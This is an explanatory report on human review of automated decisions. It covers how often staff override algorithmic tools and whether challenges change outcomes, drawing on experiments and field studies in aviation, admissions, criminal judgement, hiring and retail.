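# Human review of automated decisions: how often staff override algorithms and whether challenges change the result

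## What human review is and how to tell whether it works

In human review, a person examines an automated decision or recommendation about someone, before or after it takes effect, and has the power to change it. Employers, welfare agencies, insurers, courts and social media companies all use it in some form, and many laws allow the software to be used only if there is human review. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) collected 41 laws, bills, guidance documents and manuals on human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty, all passed or proposed legislation, restrict decisions that a computer makes alone, and twelve of those give the affected person a right to human review afterwards. Another fourteen stress that a person must keep discretion over the outcome. The other seven ask for "meaningful" human input, but none defines the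 word precisely.

These rules are meant to let software provide speed and consistency while a person catches its mistakes and considers individual circumstances. But in some well-documented cases, staff follow the software nearly every time, which raises the question of whether the chance to object protects anyone. Part of the answer is arithmetic, which requires a few terms.

### Before the decision and after it

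An automated decision is one that software makes about a person with no meaningful human involvement, such as when a lender's system refuses an online credit application without any employee looking at it. A decision-support tool gives a score or recommendation to a person who formally makes the decision, such as a judge who sees a defendant's risk score before deciding whether to release them.

Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), uses confusingly similar terms for human review before and after a decision. In its draft guidance on automated decision-making (ADM), *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026), "human involvement" is the part a person plays while the organisation is still deciding, and "human intervention" is the review that someone can request after an automated decision has been issued.

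Review before the decision requires nothing from the affected person and can prevent harm altogether, but the reviewer often has little information beyond the data the software has already processed. Review afterwards happens only if the person asks for it, and by then the benefit has stopped or the job has gone to someone else. But it lets the person add facts and arguments, which lawyers call representations. The decision-maker must consider them but need not change the decision. UK law gives people a right to make representations about significant automated decisions, and the current version of that right took effect in February 2026.

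Spot checks count as neither kind of review, according to the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), which interprets the UK's main data protection law. They don't qualify as involvement because some decisions are never checked, and they don't qualify as intervention because the affected person does not trigger them.

The same scoring tool can support decisions about some applicants and make the decisions about others. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, part of a report on recruitment, found that most employers believed their scoring tools only supported decisions, but the evidence indicated that the tools were making them in practice. In one case study, a manager can see every candidate's answers along with a red, amber or green score. The manager was trained to review all the scores, but concentrates on the greens and looks at some of the ambers. Because the manager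 only glances at the reds before rejecting them, those candidates receive an automated decision.

Organisations' own descriptions of their checks are therefore weak evidence. The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), a draft impact assessment, cites a government survey of organisations that use AI, in which 84% said they check its outputs, 67% reported significant checking and 2% reported no oversight. The employers in the recruitment report would presumably also have said that they check.

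### Why a low override rate is hard to read

An override is a reviewer's decision that departs from the tool's output, and the override rate is the share of outputs that reviewers override. The rate is easy to calculate from a case log but harder to interpret. Police in Spain use a system called VioGén to assess the risk of domestic violence, and an external audit found that officers followed its recommendations in 95% of cases, an override rate of about 5%. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, writes in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) that such close agreement may reflect trust in the tool but also raises doubts about whether officers are exercising their own judgement.

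A low override rate may mean that the tool is usually right. If a tool erred in 5% of cases, flawless reviewers would override it in only those cases. Staff have good reason to follow a tool whose predictions have been checked against real outcomes.

Another is deference. The reviewer accepts the output because the software produced it, and would have accepted a wrong one just as readily.

The remaining explanation is that the reviewer lacks the time, information or authority to do anything else. Under Robodebt, an Australian scheme that ran from 2016 to 2019, software compared tax records with the incomes welfare recipients had reported, and discrepancies led to debt notices. Staff were formally responsible for checking the notices, but the EDPS reports that many processed them without proper review, under internal policies and targets that put volume ahead of accuracy. Staff elsewhere may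 avoid overriding a recommendation because they fear the consequences if it later proves correct.

The explanations for reviewers' errors call for different remedies. Alberdi and colleagues (2009) warn that the term "over-reliance" may misdescribe the causes of these errors, and that the favoured responses, training and new procedures, do not address all of them. For example, teaching staff about the limits of algorithms does not fix errors caused by too little time for each case.

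Psychologists call this deference automation bias, the tendency to follow automated advice, or overlook problems it does not flag, without checking other available information. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA on work with simulated flight tasks, divides the resulting mistakes into two types. An error of omission happens when people fail to notice a problem because the automated aid did not detect it. An error of commission happens when people follow the aid's directive without verifying it, or despite contrary signs. A benefits officer who overlooks a fraudulent claim because the software did not flag it makes an error of omission. An officer who stops a payment on the software's advice, despite a payslip in the file that contradicts it, makes an error of commission. Errors of omission are especially hard to find afterwards where staff look only at flagged cases, because unflagged cases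 never enter the review log. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the strength of the bias seems to vary with the task, the interface and the reviewer's accountability. A tool's accuracy can also increase the bias. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) cites a review in which people made more of these errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation of varying accuracy.

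Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to discount algorithmic advice, especially after seeing it err, even when it is more accurate than the alternative. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, named the tendency and attributed it to people losing confidence in an algorithm faster than in a human forecaster who makes the same mistake. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, point out that this finding concerns what happens after people see an algorithm err, but that others have often cited it as a finding about how often people use algorithms in general. One office can therefore show both tendencies. A caseworker might accept a tool's scores for a year, see one embarrassing mistake, and then start rejecting good advice, which would raise the caseworker's override rate and make the decisions worse.

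### Three reviewers

The number of overrides does not show whether they improve decisions. Suppose a tool makes 10,000 yes-or-no decisions, of which 500 are wrong. Each override either corrects one of those errors or creates a new one.

Reviewer A corrects 60% of the wrong decisions and wrongly changes 1% of the correct ones. Reviewer B never overrides a decision. Reviewer C overrides 4% of decisions at random, so 4% of the wrong decisions and 4% of the correct ones change.

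| Reviewer | Overrides | Wrong decisions corrected | Correct decisions spoiled | Errors left |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 395 | 300 | 95 | 295 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 500 |
| C | 400 | 20 | 380 | 860 |

A and C have almost the same override rate, 3.95% and 4%, but A removes two-fifths of the errors, while C leaves many more than the tool would have made alone. A regulator who saw only the override rates would rank C first, even though C does worse than B, who changes none of the tool's decisions.

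What matters is where the overrides land. For yes-or-no decisions, review reduces the number of errors only if more than half of all overrides hit decisions that were wrong. About 76% of A's do, against 5% of C's. The same condition in symbols, where N is the number of decisions, E the number of wrong ones, c the share of errors that the reviewer catches and s the share of correct decisions that the reviewer spoils, is:

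cE > s(N − E)

Whether the condition holds depends on the tool as well as the reviewer. Suppose the developer improves the software until only 100 of the 10,000 decisions are wrong, and Reviewer A still corrects 60% of wrong decisions and spoils 1% of correct ones. A now corrects 60 errors but introduces 99, leaving 139 errors instead of the 100 the tool would have made alone. Review adds more errors than it removes because the 1% rate applies to 9,900 correct decisions, while the 60% rate applies to only 100 wrong ones.

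How close real reviewers come to A or C is an empirical question. Green concludes from the research that people typically override algorithms in harmful ways, though he notes an exception among child-protection staff. The example also treats all errors as equally serious, which they rarely are. A police force, for instance, might reasonably accept wrongly flagging many harmless partners to avoid missing one who is violent.

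An organisation can't tell A from C without knowing which decisions were wrong, and an override log doesn't show that. The ICO's *Human review*, a toolkit for auditors, recommends recording each override with the reasons for it, which at least lets someone else judge whether the reasons were good. Waiting to see how cases turn out works for some decisions but not for many others. An employer, for example, never learns how a rejected applicant would have done the job. A second reviewer can decide a sample of cases again without seeing the first result. Reviewers can also record their own view before seeing the tool's output, as the EDPS suggests for work that is not urgent. The organisation can then count how often they change their minds and in which direction.

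Planted cases come closest to measuring the catch rate directly. Airport security software inserts fictional threats into X-ray images at unpredictable moments and immediately shows screeners whether they spotted them. The ICO lists a similar option, "mystery shopping" exercises that use deliberately misleading information to test whether a reviewer's input is meaningful. The method covers only the mistakes that testers thought to plant. There are no agreed standard measures of human oversight, and the EDPS calls the need for them urgent.

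### What a right to object can correct

Objections add two more rates. The challenge rate is the share of adverse decisions that the affected people contest. The reversal rate is the share of contested decisions that the organisation changes in the person's favour. Neither of them gives the share of wrong decisions that a challenge route puts right. For that, three shares have to be multiplied, each taken among people who received a wrong decision:

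share of wrong decisions corrected = share of those people told × share who challenge × share who win

Here "told" means that the person learns of the decision and how to contest it, and "share who challenge" means the share of the people told. Suppose the same 500 wrong decisions all went against the person. If the organisation tells 80% of those people (400), 10% of the people told object (40), and 50% of the objectors win (20), challenges correct 4% of the wrong decisions. The other 480 errors stand, even though half of the challenges succeeded. The share corrected would be lower if some of the errors had favoured the person, because few people contest a mistake that benefits them.

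If the staff who handle objections never depart from the tool's output, no objection will change a decision, however well the organisation publicises the right to object. But a low override rate before the decision does not prove that staff will rarely change decisions after an objection, because the objection may include facts that neither the tool nor the first reviewer had.

Better hearings alone would achieve little in this example. If every objector won, objections would correct 8% of the errors. If half of the people told objected and the win rate stayed at 50%, objections would correct 20%. The greatest loss occurs when people decide whether to object, and Green gives reasons to expect this: the right puts the burden on individuals after the harm has occurred, many of them lack the means or knowledge to use it, and a remedy can be slow. Some may also fear that complaining will count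 against them. For that reason, *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) advises against judging an objection process by the number of cases it receives. There can be few complaints because the tool works well, or because people are afraid to object or don't know that they can.

Published reversal rates are also hard to interpret, because they include people whose decisions were correct. Suppose 60 such people object alongside the 40 in the example, and all 60 lose. The reversal rate drops from 50% to 20%, but the review process still corrects the same 20 errors. A reversal rate of 50% does not mean that half of all adverse decisions are wrong, since people with strong cases may be more likely to object.

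Reversals can still help people who never complained. The ICO tells organisations to monitor the results of these reviews, because a system may be faulty if its decisions are regularly changed when people challenge them. If 20 of 500 wrong decisions are reversed and share a cause, they could lead the organisation to the other 480, provided someone compares the cases and reopens files nobody has complained about.

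## Experiments on deference to automated advice

In experiments, researchers plant wrong recommendations, so they know which ones a reviewer should have rejected. This avoids the main weakness of an override log. Researchers can also give a comparison group no advice, or the same advice from a person.

### Simulated flights

In 1999 Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published the first direct comparison of people doing the same cockpit tasks with and without a computer aid. Eighty students each completed eight short simulated flights. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while watching four gauges and a map, and pressed a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point. Half the students had an aid that announced these events and told them how to respond. The researchers told this half that the aid was highly reliable but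 could fail, and that the gauges were always right.

The automated aid failed to announce six of the 100 events and gave a wrong instruction on another six. Students with the aid overlooked 41% of the events it failed to announce, while students without it overlooked 3% of them. Aviation Today's *Safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000) reports that when the aid gave a wrong instruction, students followed it about 65% of the time, even though their instruments contradicted it.

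The aid still helped on balance. Students with the aid averaged 88.7 correct responses out of 100, compared with 83.7 for students without it, according to Skitka's NASA report. The aided students gave about 11 more correct responses on the 88 events where the aid was right, and about 6 fewer on the 12 where it was silent or wrong. At those rates, the aid would have stopped helping if it had failed on about one event in five. This assumes students would have relied just as heavily on a worse aid, which they might not have.

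The students did not overestimate the aid either. They guessed it announced about 81% of events, when it announced 94%. Those who felt it had taken over responsibility for the gauges and map made more errors of both kinds. This looks more like a division of labour than blind faith in computers, and Skitka compared it to the way people make less effort in a group than alone.

Professional pilots made similar mistakes. In simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco, nearly all of them shut down an engine after a false fire warning, though the researchers had reminded them of five other signs of an engine fire. In a questionnaire afterwards, the pilots wrote that the warning alone would not be enough to diagnose a fire.

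### Advice from computers and advice from people

Skitka's students had either a computer's advice or none, so the experiment could not show whether they would have deferred to a person just as readily. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2022), in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, tested this in three studies in the Netherlands. Participants received a prediction of teachers' performance that contradicted other evidence about the teachers. Some were told the prediction came from an algorithm, others from a human expert. Participants were no more likely to follow the algorithm than the expert in either the first study (605 participants) or the second (904 participants).

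Participants may still have deferred to the algorithm as much as to the human adviser. That would be a problem for human review, and replacing the software with a human adviser wouldn't solve it.

The second study also varied the teachers' ethnic background. Participants were more likely to accept a prediction of poor performance when it concerned a teacher from a negatively stereotyped minority. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc use the term "selective adherence" for following advice when it fits a stereotype and discounting it when it doesn't. The effect was no stronger for algorithmic advice than for human advice.

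Alon-Barkat and Busuioc recruited 1,345 civil servants for the third study. The civil servants did not favour the algorithm over the expert either, but they showed no selective adherence. The study took place shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which public authorities had relied on an algorithm with discriminatory results, and the researchers suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. That is plausible, but the third study differed from the second in both participants and timing, so civil servants might have behaved this way without the scandal.

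Other experiments also suggest that people prefer advice that agrees with them. Dutch police officers who tried a mock predictive policing system followed the recommendations that matched their intuitive judgement, according to *‘Just like I thought’*. Such officers may well reject a faulty recommendation that seems odd to them, but they would also reject a sound one that conflicts with a prejudice, which limits how far a fair tool can correct a biased reviewer. In an experiment by Green and Chen, participants assessing American defendants deferred more to the algorithm when it rated a black defendant as high risk or a white defendant as low risk.

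Biased advice can also create a preference that people did not show before. *BiasLab* (2026), a paper on measuring bias in language models, describes a hiring experiment that appears to be Wilson, Sim and colleagues' *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025). It reports that people selected candidates from different racial groups at equal rates without AI assistance. When a race-biased AI made recommendations, they selected the candidates it favoured up to 90% of the time. Selective adherence alone can't easily explain this result, because the participants had shown no overall preference for the advice to confirm.

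Real software has shown bias similar to that in the experiment. When Wilson and Caliskan tested language models on résumé screening, the models favoured names associated with white people in 85% of cases. A recruiter may find each recommendation reasonable, because the pattern appears only when someone compares many decisions.

### Reviewers with no extra information

The students in the flight simulator could have caught every wrong instruction by checking their instruments, but many reviewers have nothing equally reliable to check. *Putting a human in the loop* (Sele and Chugunova, 2024) studied people who had only the information the algorithm had already used.

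The 292 participants, mostly students in Switzerland, predicted American high-school students' percentile ranks in a national maths test. Each of 20 profiles listed nine facts about a student, such as family socio-economic status and favourite subject. Participants chose whether to receive recommendations from a statistical model or from another person, knowing that both missed the true rank by 15 to 20 percentiles on average. The researchers required 108 participants to submit the recommendation unchanged and let the other 184 adjust it first. Both groups could earn a bonus for accuracy.

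The people who could adjust the recommendations did so 63% of the time, so their approval was hardly a formality. Yet their predictions were slightly worse, missing the true rank by 18.0 percentiles on average, against 17.4 for the group that could change nothing. They adjusted 60% of the worst quarter of recommendations, which missed by at least 26 percentiles, and 64% of the rest. They also made smaller adjustments to the worst recommendations than to the others.

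People adjusted human and algorithmic recommendations equally often, but changed the algorithmic ones by about 0.9 of a percentile less. Here too, most of the problem came from how people handle advice from any source.

The difference between 60% and 64% is small. Participants did not do better because a recommendation misses by 26 percentiles when a student did far better or worse than similar students usually do, and little in the profile would reveal that. They also received no feedback to learn from. Like Reviewer C in the earlier example, they made changes without knowing where the errors were. The experiment is a fair test of reviewers who see only a score and the data behind it, but a poor one of reviewers who can telephone the applicant.

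Participants who could make adjustments were more confident in their predictions (48 against 41 on a 100-point scale) and chose the algorithm over the human adviser 7 percentage points more often. Adding human review could therefore make staff happier to use the software while making decisions less accurate.

### Admissions officers with a full file

Experienced staff with more information may behave differently. In *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment during a real admissions cycle at a selective American university. Officers saw a score from 1 to 10 beside each application, based on a model's prediction of whether the university would admit the applicant. The uncertainty in the title arises because two equally good models can score the same person differently.

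The researchers trained one model on a single year of past decisions and another on two years. The models were about equally accurate overall, but they gave different scores to 73% of the 19,545 applicants. For each application, the researchers randomly chose which model's score officers saw. No applicant received a score from a model known to be worse, so the experiment was easier to justify than one that deliberately showed officers bad advice.

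Where the two models disagreed, showing the higher score raised the admission rate by an estimated 0.42 percentage points, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Larger gaps between the scores did not produce consistently larger effects. The data rule out an average effect of more than about one percentage point. However, the university admitted only about 4% of these applicants, so a one-point effect would mean roughly a quarter more admissions among those who happened to get the higher score.

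Lee and colleagues could not tell whether the officers paid little attention to the scores or used them but discounted modest differences. The university had presented the score as a rough guide to which files deserved attention, not as a recommendation, and no score led to automatic admission or rejection. Officers also read recommendation letters, which the models had not used. Any of these conditions might explain why the officers did not just follow the scores, but the experiment varied none of them.

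The study also did not test whether officers catch errors, because there is no agreed right answer about whom a university should admit. An officer who ignores the scores will ignore sound ones as well as flawed ones.

### Deciding before seeing the advice

Recording a judgement before seeing the tool's output, as the EDPS suggests, might also make reviewers more accurate. Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) tested this in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*. They asked 150 people in Spain to judge the guilt of defendants in three criminal cases from witness statements. A fictional AI system also assessed each defendant's guilt, agreeing with the witnesses in the first two cases and contradicting them in the third.

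One group judged each case before seeing the AI's assessment, then chose to confirm or change that assessment. The other group confirmed or changed the assessment first, then gave their own judgement. The table shows the share of each group who were right about the case the AI got wrong.

| Group | Own judgement | After confirming or changing the AI's assessment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Judged first | 66% | 43% |
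| Saw the AI's assessment first | 37% | 34% |

Judging first made people's own judgements much more accurate, but most of the advantage disappeared once they saw the AI's wrong assessment. The remaining gap, 43% against 34%, was not statistically significant. In a second experiment, 260 people judged nine cases, three of which the AI got wrong. When they confirmed or changed the AI's assessments, 31% of those who had judged first got all three of these cases right, compared with 30% of the others.

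Few participants fully accepted the AI's wrong assessment (17% in the first experiment). Nearly half chose "medium" probability of guilt, although the witnesses pointed clearly one way. These participants would be counted as overriding the AI, even though its error had probably pulled them away from the right answer.

Earlier experiments gave more encouraging results. Agudo and colleagues cite one by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos in which participants identified the ingredient with the most carbohydrate in a meal. When the suggestion was wrong, participants who answered before seeing it did better and followed it less than those who saw it first, though they still sometimes followed it. Together, the experiments support recording the reviewer's first judgement, but they give less reason to expect the reviewer to stick to it.

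An organisation could preserve the benefit by adopting the procedure Agudo and colleagues suggest, in which the person decides first, the AI gives a second opinion, and an auditor or committee settles any disagreement. This requires a full human judgement in every case and more staff time in disputed ones, which would remove much of the saving that led the organisation to buy the software. People who judge without the tool can also miss good advice. In the first experiment, 63% of people who had already seen the AI's assessment were right in both cases where it was correct, compared with 35% of those who judged alone. The second experiment found no significant difference of this kind.

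### Explanations, training and accountability

In the police experiment, explaining the recommendations had no effect on officers' trust in them. An explanation might still help a reviewer find a particular mistake, even if it doesn't change how much they trust the recommendations. But explanations also give staff more to read, and Sele and Chugunova warn that showing every factor an algorithm has used could overwhelm reviewers.

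Skitka tested training in a second flight experiment with 144 students, who worked alone or in pairs. She told one group that they could verify the aid's instructions against the instruments, and another that they must. A third group also learned about omission and commission errors and how to avoid them. Half the participants saw the word "Verify" beside every instruction.

Students who had been told only that they could verify the aid's instructions followed an average of 3.84 of the six wrong ones. Those who had to verify followed 3.31, which was not a statistically significant improvement. Those who had been taught about the errors followed 2.59, or 43%, so the training prevented about a third of these mistakes. It did not help students catch events that the aid failed to announce. The "Verify" prompt and the second crew member made no significant difference to either type of error.

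Two busy students watching the same screen were no more likely to catch the computer's mistakes than one. Both were responsible for watching the instruments, although the co-pilot also had to solve multiplication problems, which stood in for a co-pilot's other duties. The result matters for organisations that add another signature to a decision. Skitka did not test a second reviewer who works without seeing the first result, as in the sampling method described earlier.

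The evidence on accountability is mixed. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 students identified targets in a simulated combat task, using an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Students with the less reliable aid made more errors, but this difference disappeared among those the researchers held accountable. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found no significant effect when they imposed accountability on professional pilots, though pilots who said they felt accountable checked the automation more often and made fewer errors. Careful pilots may simply feel more accountable, in which case an employer could not produce the same effect by issuing a policy.

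The pilots' accounts of their own decisions were also unreliable. Mosier and colleagues found that pilots often remembered seeing expected signs that had not been there. A reviewer who agrees with a wrong recommendation might likewise sincerely report having checked the evidence, so an auditor needs to compare the written reasons with the file.

Accountability can also discourage staff from overriding a tool. If a supervisor asks for reasons only when staff depart from the tool's advice, agreeing with it is easier and safer. Holding staff responsible for accuracy avoids this problem if the organisation can find out which decisions were wrong.

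### From experiments to offices

Agudo and colleagues modelled their task on RisCanvi, a system that estimates the risk of prisoners in Catalonia reoffending. Officials there disagree with its output only 3.2% of the time, whereas most participants in the experiments refused to confirm a wrong assessment. However, the 3.2% covers all of RisCanvi's outputs, while the experimental result covers only assessments that the researchers had made wrong.

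But the officials also work under different conditions. Another person must validate any change they make to a risk rating, while participants in the experiment just clicked one of two buttons. The researchers made the evidence in their second experiment clear enough that anyone who read it could spot the AI's mistakes, whereas a prison official has to predict what someone will do after release. Only about 18% of the prisoners whom RisCanvi rates as high risk go on to reoffend, and the system does not show officials this figure.

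Officials may also know things that students and online volunteers do not. Lee and colleagues cite a study of advisers at Georgia State University in which about two-thirds of the advisers' interventions plausibly drew on information the algorithm lacked. However, Dratsch and colleagues found in 2023 that wrong suggestions made radiologists less accurate at reading mammograms, regardless of their experience.

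The laboratory participants had no queue of waiting claimants, no weekly target and no supervisor who could discipline them. They used the tool in a single session, while a caseworker may use one for years and either learn where it fails or stop checking its advice. The percentages from these experiments are therefore not reliable estimates of how often officials accept bad advice.

The comparisons between remedies are more useful, because checking was in several respects easy in the laboratory. The flight students could verify an instruction by glancing at a gauge that was always right, but ordering them to verify made no reliable difference. The same order seems unlikely to work better in a benefits office, where checking a claim might mean telephoning an employer while other cases wait. A remedy that works in the laboratory may still fail in the office, since staff may lack the time to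 use it or the authority to act on what they find.

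## Managers who overrule tested tools in hiring and retail

Employers know how long each recruit stays and retailers know how much of each product they sell, so researchers can compare a tool's advice with outcomes in workplaces where managers use it every week. Managers in these studies often overrode their tools, and doing so usually made the results worse.

### A hiring test with three grades

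Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied 15 firms that bought a job test from the same provider. The firms were filling low-skilled service jobs, similar to data entry or call-centre work, in which people work alone at a single task. Applicants answered online questions about their technical skills, personality and likely reactions to situations at work, and an algorithm graded them green (48% of applicants), yellow (32%) or red (20%). The provider had built the algorithm from records of how earlier recruits performed, so it was a tested tool, one whose predictions had been checked against real outcomes. The firms encouraged recruiters to consider the grade but let them hire whomever they preferred.

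The provider sold the test mainly as a way to reduce staff turnover. Half of the recruits who left did so within 99 days, and the firms had paid for several weeks of initial training.

The researchers had records of 265,648 hires at 127 locations, about two-thirds of them from before testing. Because locations adopted the test at different times, the researchers could compare people hired with and without it while allowing for lasting differences between locations. Testing lengthened the average job by just over 25% after adjusting for recruits who were still employed when the data ended, and by about 14% when only jobs that had ended were counted. The 14% figure is close to the 15% in *Testing versus Manager Discretion in Hiring*, a summary of the paper's first version by the US National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), which issued that version.

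The firms made this gain while recruiters were free to ignore the grades. Hoffman and colleagues then asked whether that freedom increased or reduced the gain.

### Inferring exceptions from hiring records

The data did not show why a recruiter had departed from a grade, so the researchers inferred "exceptions" from who got the job. They counted an exception when a recruiter hired a yellow applicant while a green one went unhired, or a red applicant while a yellow or green one went unhired.

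The researchers divided the number of exceptions by the largest number possible with the same applicants and jobs. A simple count would mislead, because a recruiter with many jobs to fill and few green applicants has to hire some yellows. Suppose five green, three yellow and two red applicants compete for two jobs, and the recruiter hires one green and one yellow. The yellow was hired ahead of four greens, which counts as four exceptions. The maximum is 16, because hiring both reds would have put each of them ahead of eight better-graded applicants. The exception rate is 4/16, or 25%.

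The average rate was 22%, which does not mean that recruiters overrode 22% of the grades. A recruiter who picked at random from a pool with the average mix of grades and the average hiring rate would have a rate of about 32%, so the real recruiters followed the test, but loosely.

A recruiter might make an exception because of something useful they learned in the interview, or because of prejudice or misjudgement. The records don't show which it was in a single case. But if recruiters made exceptions only when they knew better than the test, those who made more exceptions should have hired better staff.

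That reasoning works only if the recruiters were choosing from similar applicants. Where green applicants have better offers elsewhere, a recruiter might hire more yellow applicants and lose staff faster without having misjudged anyone. So the researchers compared recruiters at the same location who had similar numbers of applicants, hiring rates and shares of each grade. They also averaged each recruiter's exceptions over many months, so that one weak batch of green applicants would matter less.

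Recruiters who made more exceptions hired people who left sooner. Where the exception rate was one standard deviation higher, hires stayed for about 6% less time. The researchers estimate that staff would stay about 15% longer at a firm whose recruiters all made few exceptions (the 10th percentile) than at one whose recruiters all made many (the 90th). Testing also helped less at locations that followed the grades less closely. It increased how long hires stayed by about 26% at locations with an average exception rate, but by only about 10% where the rate was one standard deviation higher.

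Some applicants whom a recruiter passed over were hired in a later month, which allows a more direct comparison. Passed-over greens stayed about 4% longer than the yellows hired ahead of them, a difference that could be due to chance. The gap was clearer when a recruiter had preferred a red, with passed-over greens staying about 14% longer and yellows about 12% longer. NBER's summary gives larger figures (8%, 24% and 17%), but Hoffman and colleagues reduced all three when they revised the paper in 2017. The results are therefore fairly good evidence against hiring a red ahead of better-graded applicants, but weak evidence against preferring a yellow to a green.

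Even this comparison leaves out applicants rated green who were never hired. If recruiters had noticed real faults in them, the greens who were hired later were better candidates, and the comparison makes the test look better than it is.

### Should firms limit discretion?

Hoffman and colleagues suggest firms in this position may want to limit discretion, particularly for recruiters who make many exceptions. They also mention giving recruiters more feedback on how their hires turned out, or tying recruiters' pay to those outcomes.

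Length of stay is only one measure of a good employee, and a recruiter might knowingly choose someone who will leave early but work faster. The researchers also had output per hour for about a quarter of hires. They found no sign that recruiters who made more exceptions hired faster workers, and any such benefit was tiny at most. These data don't measure the quality of the work or fairness to applicants. If the format of an online test puts a disabled applicant at a disadvantage, a recruiter may be right to disregard the grade, whether or not that person stays long.

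The method can also count false exceptions, because the researchers could see who was hired but not who received an offer. A yellow applicant hired after every green applicant had declined would look like an exception. The researchers repeated the analysis using only pools with at least as many green applicants as jobs, which covered 84% of hires, and got the same result. False exceptions are less likely in those pools, though still possible.

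A harder problem is that the finding concerns averages. Nobody assigned discretion to recruiters at random, and the main result compares recruiters rather than good and bad exceptions. A recruiter who made ten exceptions, four of them well judged, could easily have worse results than a colleague who made none. A strict limit would prevent the four good exceptions too. The paper acknowledges that limits could be bad for recruiters who have valuable information and could demoralise staff.

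These recruiters were also poorly placed to improve on the test. They generally did not supervise the people they hired, so they had little chance to learn from their mistakes, and the work was simple enough for a questionnaire to predict fairly well. Human judgement may add more in skilled work. Hoffman and colleagues cite research in which reviewers of scientific proposals added useful information that CVs and other measurable data lacked.

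### Overriding stock and price recommendations

Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020), in *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power*, worked with a car-parts retailer whose software identified products to remove from particular stores. The company's merchants, who manage its product range, could override the software and keep a product in stock. For each product, the retailer followed the software in a random 15% of stores and the merchants in the rest. The overrides reduced profitability by 5.77% overall. They increased profits on products whose sales were still growing but reduced them on mature and declining ones. Software that learns from past sales presumably has less data to use when a product is new.

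In another study of a car-parts retailer, Choi, Forker, Grabner and Sedatole examined how often such overrides were right. They describe the results in FM magazine's *How human intervention can improve predictive analytics’ performance*. In one product category, managers overrode about 48% of the model's recommendations on what to stock. Overrides that were probably mistaken made up 38% of all decisions, and justified overrides made up about 10%. In another 10% or so of decisions, managers accepted a recommendation that they could have improved.

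By these figures, only about one override in five was justified. If the model was right wherever an override was unwarranted, accepting every recommendation would have been right about 81% of the time, compared with 53% for the managers. They overrode roughly half of the model's mistakes and nearly half of its sound recommendations, which is close to overriding at random. The participants in Switzerland similarly adjusted good and bad predictions alike.

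The managers' overrides improved stocking decisions where the model had little history to learn from or where demand was volatile. They did worse under pressure from the independent owners of some stores. According to the managers, these owners were more careful about spending cash and saw the model as a sales ploy. When managers overrode the model for independently owned stores, they reduced the stock 37% of the time, compared with 7% for company-owned stores, and often dropped parts that would probably have sold.

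*Believing in Analytics* (Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca, 2023) examined software that recommends clearance prices at the fashion chain Zara. The software had raised clearance revenue by 5.8% in a pilot, but in the winter sales of 2010 managers departed from 39% of its recommendations in countries where Zara owned the stores and 54% in countries with franchises. Their pay rose with revenue, so they had reason to want the software to work. But they kept cutting prices, as they always had, when stock looked unlikely to sell out by the end of the sale. The software sometimes recommended holding a price even if that left stock unsold, because doing so earned more overall. Its median recommendation was no price cut that week, while the managers' median decision was a cut of about 20%.

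Zara let managers override the software's recommendations but changed the information on their screens. It first added the revenue measure that the software was maximising, which made no significant difference. A year later it added each manager's own figure for the same week of the previous year. Franchise managers then followed the recommendations about 9.5 percentage points more often, relative to managers of Zara's own stores. The company introduced the changes everywhere at once, so something else could have contributed, but the results suggest that managers needed a number they could interpret.

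### Blocking some overrides but not others

If bad overrides have a recognisable cause, a company can stop those and leave the rest alone. Özdemir and Tenhiälä explored this in *Discretion in Automated Supermarket Replenishment*, a study of staff who order packaged meat and ready meals for an upmarket European supermarket chain. Software proposes each order, and staff can change it. The researchers found that staff were more likely to reduce an order if the product had recently sold out, although one might expect them to increase it. The researchers attribute this to staff treating recorded sales as demand and forgetting the customers who found an empty shelf.

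In a second dataset, staff reduced 842 of 3,901 proposed orders, and the product then ran out in 154 of those cases. The other 688 reductions saved stock costs without causing a shortage. Özdemir and Tenhiälä estimated the effects of three rules for blocking reductions. The last column below shows the estimated extra profit divided by the extra cost of holding stock, so a rule pays for itself only if the figure is above 1.

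| Reductions blocked | Number blocked | Number that had led to a shortage | Extra profit per unit of extra cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Smaller than average | 549 | 111 | 0.6 |
| Larger than average | 293 | 43 | 1.5 |
| Made within a week of the product selling out | 128 | 51 | 4.3 |

In simulations from two stores, the most profitable rule blocked only 15% of the reductions. About 40% of the blocked reductions had led to a shortage, compared with 14% of those the rule would have allowed. Staff might react to a block in ways the researchers did not model, but the simulations show how much a company can lose by treating all overrides alike.

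The size of an override is a less reliable guide to whether it helps. *Forecast value added in demand planning*, which pooled about 147,000 sales forecasts from six studies, found that human adjustments typically improved accuracy for just over half of products. Downward adjustments usually helped, particularly large ones, but in the supermarkets, blocking large reductions was profitable.

Frequent overrides can also reveal a fault in the tool. Van Donselaar and colleagues (2010) found in *Ordering Behavior in Retail Stores and Implications for Automated Replenishment* that supermarket managers consistently changed automated orders. The researchers studied why and used the results to devise a way to improve the software.

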